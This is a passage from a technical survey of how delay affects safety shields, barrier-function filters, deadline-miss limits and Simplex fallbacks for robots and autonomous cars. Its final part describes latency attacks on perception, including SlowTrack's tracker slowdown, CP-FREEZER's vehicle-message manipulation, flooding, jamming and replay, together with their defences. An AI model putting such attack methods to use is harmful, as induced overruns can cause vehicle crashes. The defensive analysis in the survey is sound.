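Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tested their shields in the driving simulator CARLA. The shields checked the actions of CARLA's standard driving program, modified to be more reckless, but they would check a learned policy's actions in the same way. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield received the other car's position and speed late. The model recorded each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 m and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.15 million combinations before counting in-flight actions. Each car could accelerate, brake or coast, and each step lasted 0.5 s.

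The longer the delay, the earlier the shield made the car brake. Without delay, the car braked continuously until it was out of danger. With longer delays, the shield switched on and off several times in one run, because it guarded against the most dangerous move the other car could make, and the other car often made a less dangerous one. The shields prevented a collision in every situation tested.

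In the other scenario, pedestrians near a crosswalk could walk 1 m in any direction per step. The car never broke the safety rule, which forbade driving faster than 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian who was closer to the crosswalk than the car was. The table shows how long it took to compute each shield on a desktop computer before the drive.

| Delay | Intersection (s) | Crosswalk (s) |
|---|---|---|
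| None | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 step (0.5 s) | 13 | 9 |
| 2 steps (1.0 s) | 48 | 34 |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | 167 | 119 |

Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that the shield sometimes had no approved action left, which they attribute to discretisation errors. Real positions and speeds fall between the model's values, so rounding can put the car in a state that the game had ruled out. The proof did not cover those moments, though no violation followed. The model's deliberately weak brakes may have helped, since at the assumed 2 m/s² a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 100 m to stop, three times as far as at 6 m/s².

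### Accepting a small risk

Preparing for every possibility can make a robot so cautious that it gets little done. *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali, 2023) instead presents a shield that guarantees safety with a chosen probability. The robot sends its sensor data over a wireless network to a remote computer, which returns a command. The shield runs on the robot and uses the command's timestamp to determine how old the sensor data behind it is.

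They model the system as a delayed-communication Markov decision process that includes how the delay changes. The delay grows by one step if no command arrives during a step, and stays the same or falls if a newer command arrives. So after a fresh command, the shield doesn't have to prepare for the maximum delay at the next step. The designer estimates the probability of each change from recordings of the network.

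A state x of this process is the augmented state together with the current delay. Let V(x) be the highest achievable probability of staying safe from x onwards. It is 0 in unsafe states. In all others, V(x) is the largest value of Q(x, a) over the available actions a, where

Q(x, a) = Σ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′),

summed over the possible next states x′. Q(x, a) is thus the probability of staying safe if the robot takes action a now and the safest available actions afterwards. The shield approves a if Q(x, a) is at least some threshold ε. If no action reaches the threshold, it approves only the safest one.

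A shield with a threshold of 0.95 can still allow runs that are less than 95% safe, as an example adapted from Cano Córdoba's thesis shows. Suppose a robot can either stop, which is perfectly safe, or continue. Continuing causes a collision with probability 0.05 and otherwise leads back to the same choice. The Q-value of continuing is 0.95, which is the probability of staying safe if the robot continues once and then stops. The shield therefore approves continuing every time, and a robot that continues 14 times has a 51% chance of a collision.

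Narasimhan and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the combined behaviour of policy and shield. Their algorithm starts with ε = 0 and raises it in small steps, calculating at each value the probability that the shielded policy stays safe. It stops when this probability reaches the target. They prove that the search succeeds for any target that the safest possible policy could meet. If the policy is unknown, for instance when a person is steering, the algorithm assumes the worst choices that the shield would approve. The guaranteed probability is an average over starting states, so the risk can be higher from an unfavourable start.

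### The small-car test

Narasimhan and colleagues tried the shield on a one-tenth-scale car that had to follow another car as closely as possible without coming nearer than 0.2 m. The car sent its laser scans over busy Wi-Fi to a remote computer, which ignored the delay when it calculated the commands. The car broke the 0.2 m limit without the shield but kept to it with the shield on.

During the first 10 s, the delay was below 100 ms and the average following distance was under 1.25 m. When the delay rose to about 200 ms, the distance grew to around 1.5 m. The leading car moved unpredictably, so delay may not explain the whole difference. But simulations show the same tendency, with fewer starting states allowing the chosen probability of safety as the maximum delay increased.

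The team also tested a shield that treated every observation as if it had the maximum delay. The car still kept to the limit, but followed at a greater distance. Modelling how the delay changes therefore let the car follow more closely without breaking the limit in these tests.

The runs do not establish a particular probability of safety. For this test, the team set the threshold for single actions to 0.95, which does not guarantee a 95% chance of safety over the whole run. A few successful runs also cannot distinguish a 95% chance of safety from a 99% chance.

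### What the guarantee depends on

Each proof is about a model, so it covers the real machine only while the machine and its surroundings stay within the model's limits. In the CARLA intersection test, the model limits both cars' braking to 2 m/s². That is cautious for the shielded car, but the game would no longer cover the situation if the other driver braked at 6 m/s². The published game also checks for collisions only at the end of each step, and a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m between checks. The observations must be correct as well as recent enough, since a shield cannot allow for a pedestrian the camera system missed.

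The delayed-communication model has a similar gap. It counts only violations that appear in the latest state available to the robot. When the delay falls from three steps to none, that state jumps four steps ahead and skips three states. A brief violation in one of the skipped states goes uncounted unless the designer makes every unsafe state permanent in the model.

Cano Córdoba's thesis lists three main limitations: the method needs a deterministic model, it is too cautious, and its behaviour is undefined outside the model. The thesis concludes that the method is "not ready to be implemented in today's technology".

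Real delays must also stay within the assumed bound, because an observation older than the bound can leave the machine in a state the shield never checked. The small car's model covered delays up to about 300 ms, in three steps of 100 ms. On the library Wi-Fi that Wikman and colleagues recorded, the network delay alone once reached about 390 ms. The model also predicts the next delay only from the current one, so if a single packet gets through quickly during a bad period, it predicts delays as if the link had recovered.

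The size of the state space limits the delay a shield can cover. For a system with |S| states, |A| actions and a random delay of up to τ steps, Narasimhan and colleagues put the number of states with the delay included at up to the order of |S| · (|A| + 1)^τ · (τ + 1). Many of these states never occur, so their two simulations had fewer. The times in the table are for calculating the highest probabilities of safety.

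| Delay | Car following: states | Time (s) | Grid world: states | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 484 | 0.015 | 8,192 | 1.7 |
| Always 1 step | 2,420 | 0.044 | 40,960 | 20 |
| Always 2 steps | 12,100 | 0.30 | 204,800 | 176 |
| Always 3 steps | 60,500 | 2.2 | 1,024,000 | 1,424 |
| Random, up to 3 steps | 75,504 | 34 | 1,277,952 | 3,957 |

Each step of constant delay multiplies the number of states by five. Allowing the delay to vary adds only about a quarter more states, but the calculation takes 3 to 16 times as long.

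A shield can check a large robot model's actions as easily as a small network's, but the shield's model of the surroundings has to stay small. This conflicts with the thesis's suggestion of using a finer model to remedy discretisation errors. At the CARLA intersection, each of the last two steps of delay multiplied the computing time by about 3.5. If a designer shortened the steps from 0.5 to 0.1 s, the same 1.5 s delay would span 15 steps instead of 3. If computing time kept growing at that rate with each step, computing the shield would take about 18 years, even without a finer grid of positions and speeds.

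## How can a continuous safety filter allow for delay?

A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is non-negative inside the safe set. At every moment, a safety filter uses h and the machine's equations of motion to work out which actions will keep h from becoming negative. Unlike a shield, the filter doesn't need a finite list of situations, so it doesn't have to round positions and speeds to a grid.

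### Changing an action as little as possible

Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, consider machines whose state x changes at the rate x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

h′(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x),

where h′ is the rate at which h changes under the action u, and α is a positive constant. The function h may fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and may not fall at all once it reaches zero. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never becomes negative. To count as a control barrier function, h must leave at least one action that satisfies the condition in every safe state.

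The filter leaves the policy's action unchanged if it satisfies the condition. Otherwise it chooses the closest action that does:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to h′(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x).

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

### A point and a wall

Suppose a point is at distance x from a wall and the policy chooses its speed u towards the wall, so x′ = −u. With h = x, the barrier condition becomes u ≤ αx. If α is 5 per second and the policy wants to move at 1 m/s, the filter allows this until the point is 0.2 m from the wall. From there, the filter lowers the speed in proportion to the distance, and the point never reaches the wall.

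Now suppose each command takes effect after a delay T, but the filter still uses the present distance. While the filter is limiting the speed,

x′(t) = −α · x(t − T).

This is the same equation as for the proportional controller discussed earlier, so the point crosses the wall once αT exceeds 1/e (about 0.37). *Oscillation criteria for differential equations with several retarded arguments* (2013) credits this threshold to Myshkis, who proved it in 1950 for a wider class of equations.

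With α = 5 and a delay of 100 ms, αT is 0.5, which is too high, and a point approaching at 1 m/s hits the wall at about 0.2 m/s. At 50 ms, αT is 0.25 and the point stays clear of the wall. The point still breaks the barrier condition, because its speed settles at about 7.1 times the remaining distance per second instead of 5.

One remedy is to lower α to 3.7 or less for a delay of 100 ms, which makes the point slow down earlier. The other is to use the distance at which the command will take effect. The filter knows the commands in flight, so it can subtract the distance they will still cover:

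x_p(t) = x(t) − ∫ u(s) ds, with s running from t − T to t.

This predicted distance equals x(t + T). If the filter enforces u ≤ α · x_p, the speed at time t + T is at most α times the distance at that time, so the original condition holds. At 1 m/s with a 100 ms delay, the point travels 0.1 m before a new command takes effect. The filter therefore starts lowering its commands 0.3 m from the wall, and the point starts to slow at 0.2 m, as it would without delay.

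### Predicting other cars

Molnar and colleagues proved that the same substitution works for any machine of the form above if its equations and constant delay are known exactly. The filter applies the barrier condition to the predicted state, which follows the equations of the undelayed machine. Any commands already sent but not yet carried out when the filter is switched on must be safe, because the filter can't cancel them.

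A filter cannot use stored commands to predict what other road users will do. In a cruise control simulation with a delay of 1 s, Molnar and colleagues required the car's speed in metres per second to stay below twice its distance in metres from the car ahead. With a filter that ignored the delay, the car broke this limit even while the car ahead kept a constant speed. With a filter that predicted the car's own motion and assumed a constant speed for the car ahead, the car kept to the limit until the car ahead braked at 2 m/s².

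They then added a margin for prediction error. If the car ahead accelerates or brakes at no more than a = 2.5 m/s², a prediction over T = 1 s can be wrong by up to aT = 2.5 m/s in speed and aT²/2 = 1.25 m in position. The filter assumes the worst case for both. With this margin, the car stayed within the limit but kept a slightly greater distance than necessary. With a delay of 100 ms, the two errors would be at most 0.25 m/s and 1.25 cm.

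### When the brakes are not strong enough

The point in the wall example can take on any speed at once, but a real car can brake only so hard. If the barrier condition demands more braking than the car can deliver, the quadratic program has no solution. Delay makes this more likely, because a late correction has to be stronger. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, treat the two limits together. Their filter adjusts how fast the acceleration command changes, not the command itself, so the command can have a barrier function of its own. The method has four steps:

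1. **Predict.** Starting from the present state, the filter runs the equations of motion forward over the delay, using the stored commands.
2. **Apply both barriers.** At the predicted state, it finds the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition for the distance and the one for the actuator limit.
3. **Check for conflict.** During braking, the distance barrier may require the braking command to grow at some minimum rate, while the actuator barrier sets a maximum rate. A solution exists only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum. Kiss and colleagues derive a formula for this check, and the designer has to confirm that it holds or adjust the controller until it does.
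4. **Add a margin.** The filter tightens both conditions to allow for prediction errors. The margin shrinks exponentially as h grows, so it has little effect far from the limits.

The car provably stays within both limits if prediction errors never disturb the command's rate of change by more than a value set by the margin. With larger errors, the state stays within an enlarged set, which grows with the error and includes some unsafe states. The margin can also make two otherwise compatible barriers conflict, so the check in step 3 has to include the margin.

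In their simulation, a car starts 105 m behind another at 20 m/s and aims for 24 m/s, while the car ahead holds 14 m/s. Commands take effect after 1.2 s, and the acceleration limit is 1.96 m/s² in either direction. For a gap D and a speed v, the distance barrier is

h = D − 1.8v − (14 − v)²/(2 · 1.96) − 3.

This requires a gap of 48 m at 20 m/s and 28 m at 14 m/s. The squared term is the distance by which the gap closes while the car brakes fully to match the speed of the car ahead. Including it makes the filter brake earlier and shrinks the range of states in which the two barriers can conflict.

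When the filter used the present state, the car broke both the distance and acceleration limits. With prediction, the car kept to both, and its acceleration was the same as without delay but shifted in time. The team then gave the predictor a delay of 0.6 s, half the true value. At the initial closing speed of 6 m/s, this error put the predicted gap off by about 3.6 m. The car broke the distance limit without the margin and kept to both limits with it.

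The delay was the only source of error in this test, because the car ahead never braked and the filter had that car's exact speed. Kiss and colleagues also give no bound on the disturbance for this run, so the result illustrates the margin but does not show that the theorem's condition was met.

For linear systems, designers can check for conflicts more systematically. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, use linear programs to certify regions where the filter always has a solution. They also identify conflicts that no choice of gain can remove.

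### When the delay is missing from the model

A predictor needs an estimate of the delay. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, do without one. Their filter judges each command by its effect after ℓ steps, as if the machine were going to hold that command the whole time, and requires

h(x(k + ℓ)) ≥ γ · h(x(k)),

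with γ between 0 and 1. They tested it on a simulated object whose position and speed both had limits. Commands arrived one step late, which the filter's model left out. With γ = 0.6, the object broke the limits at a horizon of ℓ = 1 and kept to them at ℓ = 3.

The wall example helps explain why. If e is the difference between the speed limit and the present speed, the filter allows the speed to rise by at most c·e per step, where c = (1 − γ)/ℓ. With the delay, e(k + 1) = e(k) − c·e(k − 1) while the filter is limiting the speed. Substituting e(k) = rᵏ gives r² − r + c = 0, which has real solutions only if c is at most 1/4. Above that value, e oscillates and falls below zero, which means the object exceeds the limit. A horizon of 1 gives c = 0.4 and a horizon of 3 gives c = 0.13, so the longer horizon works like a lower α.

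By the same calculation, a horizon longer than the delay is not always enough. With γ = 0.3 and a horizon of 2 steps, c would be 0.35, which is still too high.

The team also simulated a two-rotor aircraft, whose unmodelled lag was the time it needs to tilt. Horizons of eight 5 ms steps failed, while horizons of 20 steps for horizontal motion and 80 for vertical motion kept the aircraft within its limits. The simulations do not prove that the filter keeps the delayed aircraft safe. The underlying theory covers a system that holds each command for the full horizon, whereas the actual controller chooses a new one at every step.

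### The time the filter needs

A filter has to predict over a delay that includes its own computing time, which can be very short for small filters. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-case computing time of 28 microseconds on an electric motor drive with a control step of 150 microseconds.

With more constraints, the solver may not finish within the update period, a risk that Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) raise in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*. The solution follows a fixed formula as long as the same constraints are active, so their filter checks whether the last formula still applies and searches for a new one only if it doesn't. In a simulated aircraft, it had to search at only 8 of 3,000 steps. A real-time design still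 has to leave time for a search, since that is the worst case. To ensure that a solution always existed, the test also allowed violations of the limits at a penalty, which weakens the guarantee.

### Filters for camera-based policies

When a robot handles a bag or a stack of blocks, the equations of motion and a formula for h are hard to write down, so a latent safety filter learns both from data. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state. A critic then estimates the lowest value that h will reach if the robot takes the proposed action and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter accepts the action if this estimate exceeds a small threshold.

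*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that takes its safety rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". The filter uses the encoder of π0.5, which took about 42 ms on a data-centre processor. The critic and the actor, a network trained to propose the safest action, each took less than 0.5 ms. When the filter replaced every rejected action with the actor's proposal, a decision took about 43 ms, which fits into the 50 ms control step.

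Switching directly to the safest action can interrupt the task, so the filter in the main experiments looked for the accepted action closest to the original. Trying 200 candidates raised the filtering time to about 220 ms, more than four control steps. The simulator waited for the filter, so the scores do not reflect this delay. The table compares the two versions, both using camera images.

| Task | Measure | Closest accepted action (220 ms) | Direct switching (43 ms) |
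|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block past obstacles | Success | 40% | 46% |
| | Collisions | 46% | 44% |
| Wiping a table | Dirt removed | 6% | 5% |
| | Collisions | 72% | 66% |
| Stacking three blocks | Stack completed | 52% | 33% |
| | Correct order | 80% | 86% |
| Stacking four blocks | Correct order | 64% | 36% |

The slower version was clearly better at completing the three-block stack and at keeping the order with four blocks. The differences on the two collision tasks are too small to mean much with 50 test scenes. On a real robot, the delay would also reduce the slower version's performance. In the wall example without prediction, α can be at most 8.6 per second with a delay of 43 ms, but only 1.7 per second with a delay of 220 ms.

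Choosing among candidates need not take this long. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 7,600 candidates in about 10 ms by having the critic score them in parallel. This suggests that much of the 220 ms is due to the implementation. Predicting each candidate's result with a learned model instead took 41 ms for 10 candidates and 115 ms for 30, and 50 candidates exceeded the graphics card's memory.

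The encoder is harder to avoid. In *CrossSafe* (2026), a filter meant for several types of robot, the encoders alone took 60 ms, longer than the 40 ms control step. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that detects obstacles and solves a quadratic program instead of using a learned critic. Its stages take about 49 ms in total, just within a 50 ms step. The policy takes another 243 ms for each chunk of 8 actions, or about 30 ms per action. The policy and the filter would exceed the step if they ran one after the other, so they must overlap.

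### What a learned model leaves unproved

The proofs for predictor-based filters need a bound on the prediction error that holds in every state the machine can reach. For a car ahead, an engineer can derive this bound from how hard cars can brake. For a learned model, tests measure the error only in recorded situations, and it may be larger elsewhere. Replacing an exact filter with a faster learned copy causes a similar problem. Wabersich and colleagues offer such a copy for when computing time is limited, but their guarantee covers only the exact filter.

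The latent state may also leave out information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, in which case the filter has to treat them alike. Even a perfect prediction of the latent state across a delay would not let the filter tell them apart.

The definition of failure can be uncertain too. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether existing vision-language models could define failure by recognising violations in images. The most accurate of eleven models detected only 56% of them, so the team calculated h from the simulator's exact distances during training. A real robot would need another source for these labels.

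Nakamura and colleagues state that they cannot give formal guarantees because of their learned components, but their filter worked well on a real arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets. Without a filter, the arm spilled the sweets in 62% of 60 trials and lifted the bag safely in 38%. With the filter, it never spilled them and succeeded in 80%. Sixty trials without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

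## What happens when the delay exceeds its assumed limit, by accident or by attack?

Ordinary faults can make delays exceed the limit that shields and safety filters depend on. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems*, cite an industry survey in which a significant share of systems had blackouts that could last more than ten control periods. Hardware resets, changes of operating mode and lost connections can cause them.

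### When no new action arrives

Suppose a machine's deviation x from its target grows by 10% per control step without control, and the motor can change it by at most 0.2 per step:

x(k + 1) = 1.1 · x(k) + u(k), with u between −0.2 and 0.2.

At a deviation of 2, the strongest correction exactly cancels the growth of 0.2 per step. Beyond 2, no controller can bring the machine back. If commands stop arriving when the deviation is 1, and the machine applies no correction, the deviation reaches 1.1⁷ = 1.95 after seven missed steps and 1.1⁸ = 2.14 after eight. A controller that takes over after seven missed steps can therefore still bring the machine back, but after eight it cannot.

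As a fallback, the machine can send zero, repeat its last action, or follow a stored plan. In the table, the last action was −0.2, and the plan contains the corrections that normally shrink the deviation by 10% per step.

| Missed steps | Deviation, sending zero | Repeating the last action | Following a stored plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 2.14 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
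| 15 | 4.18 | −2.18 | 0.21 |

Repeating the last action works well at first because that action pushed in the right direction, but by the 15th step it has pushed the machine past the limit on the other side. If a sensor error had caused that action when the true deviation was 0, repeating it would take the machine to −2.29 in eight steps, while sending zero would leave it on target. The stored plan does best here, but it can't respond to anything new, so an unexpected push of 0.1 at the start would grow to 0.26 over ten steps.

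The effect of a zero command also depends on the machine. A zero-speed command stops a robot arm, but a zero-torque command may let it sag.

Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer (2026), in *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems*, conclude that whether it is better to apply zero or repeat the last command depends heavily on the system. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues compared the two on four simulated systems, and repetition gave smaller deviations on most of them. Casbolt, Jones and Esnaola (2019), in *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss*, cite an earlier comparison that favoured zero when the network loses a large share of packets. Vreman and colleagues found that, across 133 models of industrial plants, the choice between zero and repetition affected performance far more than whether the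 computer aborted a late computation or let it finish.

Robot models that compute actions in chunks already have a stored plan to follow during a delay, but it can run out. The model in *DynamicVLA* (2026) produces 20 actions at a time and needs about 6 control steps to compute them. Its performance held up with 4 extra steps of delay. With that total delay of about 10 steps, 10 of the 20 actions are out of date when they arrive, and the other 10 last just long enough to cover the wait for the next chunk. With longer delays, the robot had to wait between chunks and succeeded less often.

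A machine can combine a plan with a backup controller. In *Remote Tube-based MPC for Tracking Over Lossy Networks* (2024), a remote computer sends sequences of future commands, and the machine follows the latest valid sequence. If that sequence runs out, a local controller keeps the machine near a steady state. Unlike the planned commands, the local controller uses new measurements, so it can also correct for unexpected pushes.

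### Worst-case execution time

A designer could try to prevent deadline misses by proving that every computation finishes in time. This requires knowing the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on a given computer for any permitted input. The worst case may be longer than any time measured in a test, and a short test will probably miss rare delays, as in the one-in-a-million example.

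Even when a network performs the same calculations on every image, its computing time varies because it shares the computer with other programs. *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (2025) found that one other batch of work on the same graphics processor could raise the 95th percentile of computing time to about 1.5 times its profiled value. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), other programs still caused delays through the shared operating system, driver and memory even when a main processor core was reserved for the program that starts the network. When the graphics processor started each computation itself, the standard deviation of the computing time fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for three image networks.

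Running one network at a time makes computing times more predictable but leaves much of the processor idle. If several networks share the processor, worst-case estimates of computing time become overly cautious, according to *DARIS* (2025). Safety measures can add to the load. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes a proposal in international safety guidance to run several different networks and let them vote, which improves reliability only if the vote finishes in time.

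Special hardware makes a bound on the delay easier to prove. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a processor in which each core has its own memory, so the cores can't delay one another. The timing of the main memory still varies, so the calculation has to assume the worst case for it.

### Limits on missed deadlines

If some missed deadlines are unavoidable, a designer can limit their pattern. A weakly hard limit allows at most r misses in any s consecutive steps, or at most m misses in a row. The two kinds of limit allow very different patterns. For example, a limit of three misses in a row lets a controller miss three quarters of its deadlines.

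In the earlier example, a small deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 in a missed step (with zero as the fallback) and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 in a normal one. If every other step is a miss, each pair of steps multiplies the deviation by 1.1 · 0.9 = 0.99, so it slowly shrinks toward zero. With two misses for every normal step, each group of three steps multiplies it by 1.1² · 0.9 ≈ 1.09, so it grows.

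*Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) extends this kind of calculation to systems with many variables. It uses the joint spectral radius, which is the largest long-run growth factor per step under any permitted pattern of missed deadlines. The system is stable if this radius is below 1.

A stable system can still leave its safe region before it settles. Xu and colleagues modelled a racing car with a 20 ms control step and a maximum permitted deviation of 0.01. They calculated that the deviation stays below 0.0070 if the controller never misses two deadlines in a row. Allowing two consecutive misses raised their bound to 0.0169, although the system was still stable, with a joint spectral radius of 0.959 (below 1). The bound may overestimate the deviation, so the car might stay within the limit, but the calculation cannot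 guarantee it.

The time between bursts matters too, so Vreman and colleagues analyse a burst of misses together with a minimum recovery period. In the example, seven misses raise the deviation from 1 to 1.95, and the strongest correction then takes 32 steps to bring it back below 1. During the first 13 of those steps, one more miss would make recovery impossible.

Designing the controller from the start to handle missed deadlines can help. Seidel and colleagues did this for a Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced by a rotating arm, and their controllers clearly outperformed conventional designs. They also criticise the common assumption that the computer aborts a late computation, since most real controllers let it finish and skip the next one.

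These guarantees are for linear controllers and linear models of the machine, so they don't apply to a neural policy. They also fail if a blackout lasts longer than the limit.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers safely, doesn't require the main controller to be reliable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler controller designed to guarantee safety, and a decision module that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of protection when engineers can't completely verify a learned system.

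Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a Furuta pendulum. A small neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, runs under Linux. A separate real-time system on the same chip controls the sensors and motor and runs the backup controller. Every 2 ms, a monitor makes two checks:

- **State.** The monitor computes an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. Below 1, the backup can bring the pendulum back to balance. If the index reaches 1, the backup takes over, and it keeps control until the index has fallen to 0.1. The gap between the two values prevents constant switching.
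- **Freshness.** The monitor checks whether the network has delivered a new message. If it hasn't, Linux has missed a deadline.

In 10,000 measurements, the round trip to the network, including the network's computation, took 0.29 to 3.98 ms. The control step was 4 ms, so the slowest trip finished with about 0.02 ms to spare. At one measurement per control step, 10,000 measurements cover only 40 s, so a longer run could well include a trip that takes more than 4 ms.

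Time stamps and watchdog timers detect different faults. A time stamp shows how old a message is, provided that the sender and receiver have synchronised clocks, but it can't reveal a message that never arrives. A watchdog timer restarts with every valid message and triggers the fallback if it runs out, so it detects missing messages. However, unless it also checks time stamps, messages that arrive on time but contain old data will keep restarting it. Neither method detects a dangerous command in a fresh message.

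The watchdog must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose that in the earlier example the watchdog times out after five missed steps and the backup needs two more to take effect. From a deviation of 1, the backup takes effect just in time. From 1.5, the machine can survive only three missed steps, so the watchdog would act too late. The designer must either shorten the timeout or keep the deviation below about 1.03 during normal operation.

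For the same reason, the monitor should check where the machine will be when the backup takes effect. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left out this prediction to save computing time and because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The pendulum never became unrecoverable in their experiments.

A backup that relies on the main system's perception is subject to the same perception delays. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore provides a backup for perception as well as control, and lets the learned and safety components work together. An earlier variant, Neural Simplex, passed information from the backup to the main controller to avoid unnecessary switches.

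### Inputs that take longer to process

An attacker can cause overruns at the worst moment, so estimates of how often they happen by chance no longer apply. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that make a system compute for longer by targeting stages whose workload depends on the content of the input. For example, an object tracker compares every object it is following with every new detection, so many false detections slow it down, and the false objects can persist from one image to the next.

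SlowTrack, an earlier attack of this kind, slowed tracking by a factor of 454 on average and the whole camera system by a factor of 28. In a driving simulator, the car crashed in about 95% of runs. The difference between the two factors follows from a formula in the survey. If a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack slows it by a factor A, the total time grows by a factor of

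1 + f(A − 1).

Suppose perception takes 40 ms, including 2 ms for tracking, and the deadline is 100 ms. The attack then has to slow tracking more than 31-fold to make perception miss the deadline.

Messages between vehicles can have a similar effect. Some cars combine their own sensor data with data from other cars. In *CP-FREEZER* (2025), manipulated messages slowed this process by a factor of 90, to more than 3 s per frame, during which a car at 20 m/s travels more than 60 m. The attack succeeded in every attempt on a vehicle testbed.

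In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car crashed in all 40 car-following runs under attack and in none without it. The attack also falsified what the car detected, so delay may not have been the only cause. But delay alone can cause crashes. When Weng and Yun added a 200 ms delay to their driving networks without any attack, 83 to 100% of runs ended in a collision, compared with at most 25% at delays up to 100 ms.

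These attacks are harder to carry out in practice than the largest figures suggest. Gu, Gao and colleagues describe an independent test in which four attacks on object detectors didn't transfer between versions or sizes of the detector. The testers also concluded that the attacks could not make detection exceed time budgets of 100 to 500 ms when the targeted stage ran on a graphics processor. *TrackFlood* (2026) examined newer detectors that lack this vulnerable stage. Its attack slowed the tracker instead, but with a realistic disturbance, trackers that spend most of their time matching objects missed no deadlines.

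The most direct defence is a cap on computation, such as the limit of 20 pieces per action chunk that Lee, Park and colleagues set for their robot model. The cap has to come before the slow step. Limiting how many detections a detector outputs doesn't shorten the detector's own work, and false objects can still accumulate in the tracker.

In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) placed caps inside the tracker and removed suspicious objects. On a robot computer, the SlowTrack attack raised the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 ms, and the defence reduced it to 6.3 ms. The 99th-percentile delay of the whole perception system fell from 191 to 49 ms. The defence keeps the tracker fast but doesn't restore its accuracy, which the attack almost destroyed. It also doesn't limit delay that arises before the cap. With a tracker that also compares the objects' appearance, tracking took 10.9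 s under attack, nearly all of it before the cap.

A cap can also discard real objects, such as pedestrians on a crowded street. In one test of the defence in *TrackFlood*, the cap that restored normal speed let through only 42% of genuine detections. Separate caps do not guarantee that the total time stays within its limit, because an attacker can stay just below each cap and still make the whole system late.

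### Flooded and jammed networks

Flooding a network or a shared computer lengthens its queues, especially if it is already near capacity. Gu, Gao and colleagues describe an attack on devices that process easy images themselves and send difficult ones to a shared computer. By making easy images seem difficult, the attack roughly doubled the shared computer's load, though the attacker sent no requests of its own. In one simulation, the 99th percentile of other users' delays rose about tenfold.

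Reserving capacity for important messages protects them from this congestion. The defence in that study reserved capacity for authenticated users and limited all other requests. During a flood from many false identities, a limit on their combined work cut legitimate users' 99th-percentile delay from about 1.7 s to 85 ms. But the system then refused 52% of legitimate requests from unauthenticated users, up from 3%.

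Reserving part of a processor also has limits. *PairSight* (2026) points out that when tasks run on separate computing units of a graphics processor, they still share its cache and memory connections, so one task can slow another. Some processors can also divide the cache and memory connections, but only into a few fixed partitions.

Jamming blocks a radio link with interference, and reserved capacity can't help if no message gets through. *Controller-jammer game models of Denial of Service in control systems* (2017), a theoretical study, treats jamming as a game in which the attacker tries to stop control packets from arriving. A weakly hard limit based on ordinary packet loss gives no protection against this attacker, who can keep jamming until the misses exceed the permitted number. The machine then needs a stored plan or, for longer outages, a local backup controller.

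### Delayed and replayed messages

An attacker who controls part of a network can delay a genuine message, or record it and resend it later. If only one sensor's data arrives late, the controller may combine readings from different moments. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, shows how latency disrupts a detector that combines camera and laser data, especially when the laser data is late.

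Authentication alone doesn't detect a replay, because the recorded message was genuine. The sender therefore includes a time stamp or a sequence number and uses a secret key to compute a code from the whole message. The receiver rejects messages with a wrong code, an old time stamp or a repeated number.

Rejecting old messages prevents the controller from mistaking old information for new, but it can't recover the missing information, so a rejected message becomes a deadline miss. The receiver also has to accept some delay. If it accepts messages up to 100 ms old, an attacker can delay every message until it is almost 100 ms old. A safety proof that assumes a 100 ms delay still holds, but a controller that relies on the usual delay being shorter loses that advantage.

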